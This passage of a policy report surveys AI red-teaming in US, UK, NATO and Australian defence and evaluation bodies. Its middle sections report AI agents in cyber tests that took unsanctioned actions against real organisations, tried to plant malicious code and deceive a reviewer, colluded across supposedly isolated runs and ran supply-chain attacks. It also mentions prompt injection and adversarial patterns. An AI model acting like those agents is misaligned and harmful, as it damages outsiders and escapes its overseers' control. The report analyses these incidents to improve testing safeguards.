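CISA's tasks are mostly defensive, and the order does not make it a red team for AI models. The order does not name CAISI, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones, which focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The order leaves the biological and chemical tests to the voluntary agreements. The nuclear agency could still take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, but how much testing for nuclear risks continues is not public.

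The NSA now has a central part in certifying the military's cyber red teams and in judging how well AI models can hack. Neither task requires it to test how well AI systems withstand attacks.

### Attacking safeguards and measuring capability

The institutes both attack models' safeguards and measure dangerous capabilities. Both activities go by the name of AI red-teaming, but they answer different questions.

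Suppose a model without safeguards completes an attack on a practice network in 6 of 10 runs. Testers then spend 40 hours on the public version before they find a jailbreak, and with it the model completes 2 of 10 runs. The first result shows what an attacker could do with the model if the safeguards failed completely or a thief stole the weights. The second shows roughly what a patient outsider could achieve today. A government needs both results, because it would overestimate the present danger if it knew only the first and could be unprepared for a better jailbreak if it knew only the second.

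Neither result shows how an enemy could harm an army that relies on the model. The enemy would be attacking the model, whereas a test of cyber capability measures how well the model can attack other systems.

### The 32-step range

AISI measures models' cyber capability on cyber ranges, which are controlled networks built to imitate real ones. An AI agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps. One of AISI's ranges takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

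An agent must be very reliable at each step to finish a long chain of them. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and the agent had one try at each, it would have to succeed about 96 per cent of the time per step to finish 30 per cent of its runs (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). At 90 per cent per step, it would finish only 3.4 per cent. This is a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry, but it helps explain why models may fail a range for a long time and then start completing it after a modest improvement.

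Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI would need around 80 attempts to cut the margin of error to 10 percentage points. A completed run also does not show whether alert defenders would have stopped the same attack on a live network.

The result is even weaker evidence of how Mythos Preview would behave if an enemy attacked it. If an army used the model to summarise email, it might follow an instruction hidden in one of the messages, and its skill at breaking into networks would not obviously protect it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which reports the competition with 22 models, found little correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. That comparison used general capability, so it is only indirect evidence about cyber skill.

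Cyber skill affects how much damage a hijacked agent can do, so a defence ministry could use the range score to estimate how serious a successful attack on its agent would be. It needs a separate test with planted documents to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Likewise, the NSA's classified tests may show that a model is very capable at hacking without showing whether it is safe to use on GenAI.mil.

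### When the system under test breaks the rules

Cyber red teams have long worried about tools that spread further than intended. Unlike those tools, which repeat behaviour a programmer wrote, an AI agent chooses its own next step and can take one nobody planned.

In July 2026, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs, including some directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test.

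The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. It ended when AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour.

Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 exceeded the limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These are poor estimates of a general failure rate because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind.

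The other five models had no recorded unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each on average. A model that took unsanctioned actions in a quarter of its runs would still take none in nine runs about 7.5 per cent of the time.

AISI found several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the agent could not solve the task within the permitted scope. But agents also went beyond the scope in runs with correct instructions. The instructions did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The term fits because the agents pursued their assigned goal by means nobody had wanted.

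It is unclear whether the agents were treating their targets as real or as part of the exercise. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), leaves the question open for the most serious case. The answer makes no difference to the people targeted, but it matters for fixing the model. Clearer instructions might help a model that took everything for a game, but one that deceives people it recognises as real needs different training.

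AISI describes this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in a controlled evaluation. That description is generous to AISI, since general network monitoring caught the activity after it had begun and someone unconnected to the institute blocked the worst attempt. AISI also emphasises that the public cannot buy these models in the tested configuration. This is less reassuring for armed forces, because a military cyber unit may want a version without the filters.

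Developers' own tests had already led to break-ins at real organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, whereas OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. A written isolation rule is therefore not enough unless somebody checks that the isolation works.

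AISI has since begun to test for such behaviour deliberately. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for a pre-release version of Astra without cyber classifiers and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulations put no outsiders at risk, but the rates could differ on a real network if a model can recognise when it is in a simulation.

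### What the incidents mean for rules of engagement

A cyber red team's rules of engagement bind people, who can ask when they are in doubt and may lose their jobs if they break the rules. Testers can put the same limits in an AI agent's instructions, but the agent may misinterpret or disregard them, so testers also need technical barriers that the agent cannot change. AISI reached a similar conclusion after July, and now intends to grant internet access only when someone has justified it, monitor runs as they happen, and limit in advance how far an agent could go.

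Any test of a software agent needs isolated accounts, activity logs and a human supervisor. The rules should also list every system the agent may reach, and the network should block all others. Before the test, someone should complete the task by the intended route, since an agent given an impossible task may try a forbidden route. Testers should clear out accounts and files after every run so that one agent cannot leave help for the next.

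Cyber rules already specify whom the red team tells, but mostly within the organisation that agreed to the test. The people AISI's agents contacted had not agreed to take part. AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left and notify the users involved. Rules for agent tests should establish beforehand who notifies outsiders, particularly when a contractor runs the test and could expect the developer to do it.

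The researcher Sayash Kapoor told AP that earlier evaluation methods measured only the final result and could miss a huge mistake along the way. If a range awards a point for reaching the protected data, an agent that took a forbidden route would still score. Testers should check the whole record of the agent's actions, score the run as a failure if the agent left the permitted scope, and separately note the skill it showed.

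The law on such accidents is less settled than the engineering. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers illegally. It does not discuss a government or company tester whose agent breaks into one by mistake.

Tighter network controls can make a test understate the danger, because an agent that cannot download a common tool may fail at a step that a real attacker would manage easily. Testers can reduce the problem by storing copies of such tools inside the range, but they can't copy the whole internet. AISI wants detailed network controls that preserve most of the realism. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October and acknowledged that work remained.

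### Voluntary tests, short deadlines and secret results

The most common objection to government testing is that companies can refuse it. The June order rules out any compulsory licence or approval before release. Companies still have reasons to cooperate, including early warning of flaws and good relations with a large customer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But neither the companies nor the government has to disclose who took part, so outsiders can't tell which models went untested. A legal duty would close that gap, but it might also reduce the informal help that testers now get, such as model versions without safeguards, unless the law required that help too.

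Even when a company cooperates, testers have at most thirty days under the framework to set up the model, run the tests and check the results. Some developers have given their own red teams several months. More computing power can shorten a series of range attempts, but it helps less with finding a new kind of jailbreak, which can take people weeks. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a series of test runs once the estimate is precise or stable enough and shifts the remaining effort to where the uncertainty is larger. This saves time on measurement but does not speed up the search for unknown flaws.

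Testers also depend on the developer for the model and for the means to switch off its filters. They cannot easily check that the version they receive is the one customers will get. The two sides may distrust each other, since a developer wants to protect its weights and a government wants to keep its test questions secret. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working in March with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods could reduce the distrust, but they would not give testers more control over what the developer submits.

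Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August, but an official gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Five weeks later it was still confidential. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and describing a successful attack could help criminals.

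Those reasons don't apply to basic facts such as which models the government tested, how many runs it made, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. AISI published comparable facts about its own failed test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI outputs on faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify. A hospital or an allied army that buys a model currently has little besides that faith to rely on.

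CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November AP, citing two former government officials, reported that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring more influence and money to the centre, which has only $10 million a year. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders will have trouble telling which is happening.

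## AI red-teaming in other countries' armed forces and in NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires its AI projects to consider how an enemy might attack their models, and it has paid a company to develop such attacks. It has also planned a platform for testing suppliers' models before it buys them. But Britain does not appear to have announced a standing AI red team for vehicles and weapons. NATO has a plan for shared testing, and Australia has a defence AI office that coordinates adoption.

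### What the British rules require

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers every defence project that includes AI, from office software to weapons. Each project team must analyse the threats it can reasonably expect where the system will operate, including conventional security risks and ways an adversary could interfere with the AI, such as misleading inputs and poisoned training data. The team must then add safeguards and report the remaining known vulnerabilities to the risk owner, the official who decides what to do about them.

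A project team could do this analysis at a desk. The parts of JSP 936 on verification, security and assurance do not require anyone to attack the system. A team that never attacks its own model will know of few vulnerabilities to report.

The testing rules are based on the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the AI is supposed to work. Testers must show that the system performs well across this domain, including at its edges, and behaves safely in conditions outside it. If enemy action could push the system out of its domain, the project team must consider whether the system should then stop safely or keep operating.

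But an attack can happen within the domain a system was built for. The hypothetical supply truck was built to read road signs in evening light, so a false detour sign at sunset is within its domain. Testers could cover every kind of weather, light and genuine sign and still miss a false sign that sends the truck off its route.

JSP 936 also lets a project argue that its AI poses no greater risk than the people or equipment it replaces. Suppose human drivers and the self-driving truck both take a wrong turn on 1 trip in 200. Those rates don't show that the two are equally safe, because the militia's best sign misled the truck in 17 of 20 late-afternoon runs. A fair comparison would send human drivers past the same sign.

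Other rules would help a red team. Developers must set aside data for a separate verification team, and after a model is retrained, testers must check its old behaviour as well as the new. The ministry must withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. A red team that demonstrated such behaviour would therefore have more influence than most red teams do, although officials would still decide what counts as acceptable.

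The rules on access are weaker. Contracts "should" consider access to data and algorithms, which in JSP 936 is a recommendation rather than a duty (a "must"). A red team could therefore find that the contract doesn't give it the access it needs.

The ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The public version leaves out direct references to internal policies, including the one on secure design, so those policies could contain an unpublished requirement to use red teams.

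The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's central AI office, has since written a handbook for people who work on AI projects. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook recommends involving business, technical and user staff so that testing covers operational and technical concerns. That mix would suit an AI red team, but the team would also need someone to act as the adversary.

### Other British red teams

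In British defence documents, "red team" often means a decision-support team rather than one that tests AI systems. The Ministry of Defence's handbook uses "red-teaming" to mean challenging an organisation's plans and assumptions through structured critical thinking, according to Wired-Gov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026).

Britain also hires cyber red teams. Under a contract advertised on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, the contractor would simulate an adversary's attack on a specified system, report the results and replay the attack to help with repairs. The staff need either qualifications in offensive cyber work or equivalent skills, as well as a security clearance and recent experience in the defence industry. They could probably steal a model from a badly protected server, but these qualifications are not evidence that they could design a pattern to mislead it.

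### Printed patterns for Dstl

The public British work closest to AI red-teaming of military equipment comes from the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and a small company, Advai. The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds new technology for the ministry, began paying Advai in 2020 to develop attacks on image and language models, and defences against them. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* describes how Advai then worked with Dstl on printable patterns that make a vision model mislabel a vehicle or miss it. By April 2025 Advai was finishing a second phase of that work.

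David Sully, Advai's chief executive, says the company can design these patterns with or without inside knowledge of the target model. It can also make them resemble existing patterns. This would help against a drone with a human operator, who might notice a garish pattern even if the detector missed the vehicle. Patterns designed this way are probably less effective, since there are fewer colours and shapes to choose from, but DASA gives no success rates with or without this restriction.

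DASA's account is a success story about a company it paid, and relies mainly on Sully. To judge how well the patterns work, an outsider would need to know how many vehicles the detector missed, at what distances, and how well a plain cover of the same size worked, since much of the effect in Woo and Lee's tests came from covering the roof.

The patterns could also hide British vehicles from an enemy's drones, so the ministry has a reason to keep the results secret. The funding shows that Britain can have such attacks developed, but it doesn't show that anyone has tried them on Britain's own systems.

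Dstl also supports longer-term research through a defence AI research centre it founded with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Dstl's *Launching the Defence Centre for AI Research* lists using AI in war games and training models on little data among the centre's subjects. In its *Call for proposals*, the institute sought academics and companies to help write a report on the vulnerabilities of machine-learning models in defence and start a toolbox of techniques. An AI red team could use such a toolbox, but someone would still have to take it to a test range.

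### The AI Model Arena

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Centre announced a testing platform with Advai in November 2025. It builds on work with the Royal Navy, in which the ministry first ran its own side-by-side tests of models from several suppliers. According to the ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, the platform would assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The results would help officials choose which models to investigate further, before the fuller tests that precede deployment.

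According to Advai (2025), suppliers submit trained models through a common interface, and every model faces the same tests. The security tests check whether a model behaves consistently under adversarial conditions. Using the same tests makes the comparison fair, but a fixed list of attacks provides little evidence about an attacker who adapts to each model.

Ranking many models can also make the top one look safer than it is. Suppose 100 models each face 200 attacks, and every model has a true failure rate of 10 per cent. A model will fail 20 times on average, but the best of the 100 will typically fail only about 10 times by chance, giving it an apparent failure rate of about 5 per cent. The ministry can correct for this by retesting the leading models with new attacks and using only the second result.

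The Arena also tests models separately from the equipment that will carry them. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) notes that such competitions have difficulty testing AI that is already part of a platform or larger system. For example, a drone's detector might score well in the Arena but fail on the drone because the camera vibrates.

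The ministry aimed to have the Arena running by March 2026. No results appear to be public, so it is unclear how hard the security tests are or how many models have failed them.

### Dependence on outside testers

Karner and colleagues interviewed government officials and companies in late 2025. Public-sector interviewees described AI assurance in British defence as "nascent" and "not mature", although they saw "pockets of excellence" in the ministry's general testing of safety and performance. The ministry lacks technical staff and has limited secure computing, so several interviewees considered outside companies critical.

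The officials' criticism has some credibility because they were describing their own field. The case for outside companies needs more caution, because the study aimed to help the assurance market grow and some interviewees work in that market. The study also had only 15 interviews, spread across defence, the intelligence services and the police.

One interviewee wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, suppliers to test against them, and the government to check the results using its own staff or another company. The government would then decide what failure rate is acceptable. But suppliers would still do most of the testing, so the final check would have to include new attacks instead of a review of the suppliers' paperwork.

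The reliance on Advai shows how difficult it can be to keep testing independent in a small market. Advai received defence money to develop attacks, and it runs the Arena's tests. According to Find a Tender, it was also one of five companies that in December 2025 won work worth £17.5 million in total to give the Defence AI Centre technical support, including on its development programmes. Advai could therefore help develop a model and later test it. The ministry can avoid this by barring Advai from testing anything it has worked on, but then it needs a second company with similar skills.

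Britain has sites where an AI red team could run field trials without building its own ranges. Karner and colleagues mention an Experimentation and Trials Unit inside the Ministry of Defence that tests in realistic environments, and the company QinetiQ runs tests at 16 of the ministry's sites. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* recommends that British defence acquire more testing capacity so that it can judge what it buys.

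### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO cyber conference in November 2024. According to LASR (2024), it is a partnership between the government, the Alan Turing Institute, the universities of Oxford and Belfast, and Plexal, a company that connects start-ups with larger customers. The trade-press article *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* reports that the initial funding is £8.2 million and that Dstl and GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, are involved. The civilian AI Security Institute also works with LASR and Dstl.

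*Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes LASR's research, its advice on secure practice and its help bringing security products to market. LASR's first programme, LASR Validate, supported small companies working on AI security, and LASR reports that lessons from the programme shaped its later research priorities. A red team might buy tools from these companies or recruit the researchers.

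LASR does not describe itself as a red team or mention attacks on particular military systems. Its links to GCHQ could help it learn how foreign states attack AI, but any such work would probably be secret. Public sources therefore support calling LASR a research programme, but they do not show what its government members do elsewhere.

### NATO's plan for shared testing

The reliability principle in NATO's first AI strategy, from 2021, calls for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its use. The July 2024 revision adds a plan for an "Alliance-wide" system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, for which NATO intends to use test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for new defence technology.

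Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) calls the updated strategy much more detailed and directive than the earlier version. It is more detailed, but on testing it mostly lists what NATO still had to find out or arrange. The alliance wanted a better picture of the available laboratories, skilled testers and certification bodies. Its members also needed access to specialised facilities, and NATO planned to recommend a baseline of good practice.

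The test centres should be able to determine whether an AI application is safe under varied technical, procedural and operational conditions. Those conditions could include enemy interference, but the published text does not mention a red team or require testers to attack the system. A section headed "Minimising adversarial interference" is mainly about disinformation, international norms and foresight, and does not mention deceiving an ally's detector or poisoning its data. NATO published only a summary of the strategy, so the full version may contain more.

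It is unclear whether any NATO body tests military AI systems by attacking them. Karner and colleagues list "NATO AI Labs" as an example of a public testing laboratory, but the reference they give is to an AI laboratory at the Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which works on information and influence, so it is little evidence of tests on vehicles or weapons. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in 2024. Unless the standard required testers to attack a system, a certificate would be limited evidence that the system could withstand an enemy's attacks.

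Members of an alliance also have to decide how much to tell each other. Under JSP 936, a British official must be satisfied that foreign-developed AI meets British policy before the armed forces use it. To check its security, Britain would need either the model or the results of the owner's red team, and the owner may consider both secret. DARPA, for example, excludes foreign organisations from SABER. As a compromise, the owner could reasonably share the failure rate and test conditions but withhold the attack. Allies could then set limits on use without learning how to defeat the system.

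### Australia's defence AI office

Australia established a Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre in July 2024. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre* describes a central office that coordinates AI work while other parts of the defence organisation develop and deploy their own systems. The centre is also responsible for managing risk, which might involve adversarial tests, but the commission does not say who would carry them out.

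*Understanding Adversarial AI*, an article in The Forge on an Australian Defence website, covers attacks on machine-learning models and their data. It shows that the subject has reached military readers, but it is much weaker evidence of AI red-teaming than a budget, a unit or a test report would be.

### Who does the work

| Case | Team or requirement | Where it sits | What it tests | Published result |
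|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: JSP 936 | Written duty to analyse attacks | Policy for all defence projects | Models and the systems around them | Not applicable |
| UK: Dstl and Advai | Research contracts | Research laboratory and contractor | Vision models, using printed patterns | Description without measurements |
| UK: AI Model Arena | Planned testing platform | AI office and contractor | Models alone | None apparent |
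| UK: LASR | Research partnership | Government, universities and companies | No particular military system named | No military test described |
| NATO | Plan for shared testing | Network of test centres | AI applications under varied conditions | None apparent |
| Australia | Unclear | AI office coordinates adoption | Unclear | Unclear |

Britain divides the work much as the United States does. An AI office promotes adoption and helps projects apply the rules, researchers and contractors develop attacks, and cyber red teams work separately. This means no organisation has to learn everything, but nobody is clearly responsible for trying laboratory attacks on a vehicle at a range and measuring whether the mission fails. In the United States, SABER has that job for two years. Britain could give it to Dstl, which already works with people who design the attacks, with support from a cyber red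 team and the trials unit.

Two close allies are too few to show that most armed forces work this way. There is too little evidence on Australia to tell whether it has the same division, and NATO's strategy describes testing capacity the alliance wanted, not tests it had run.
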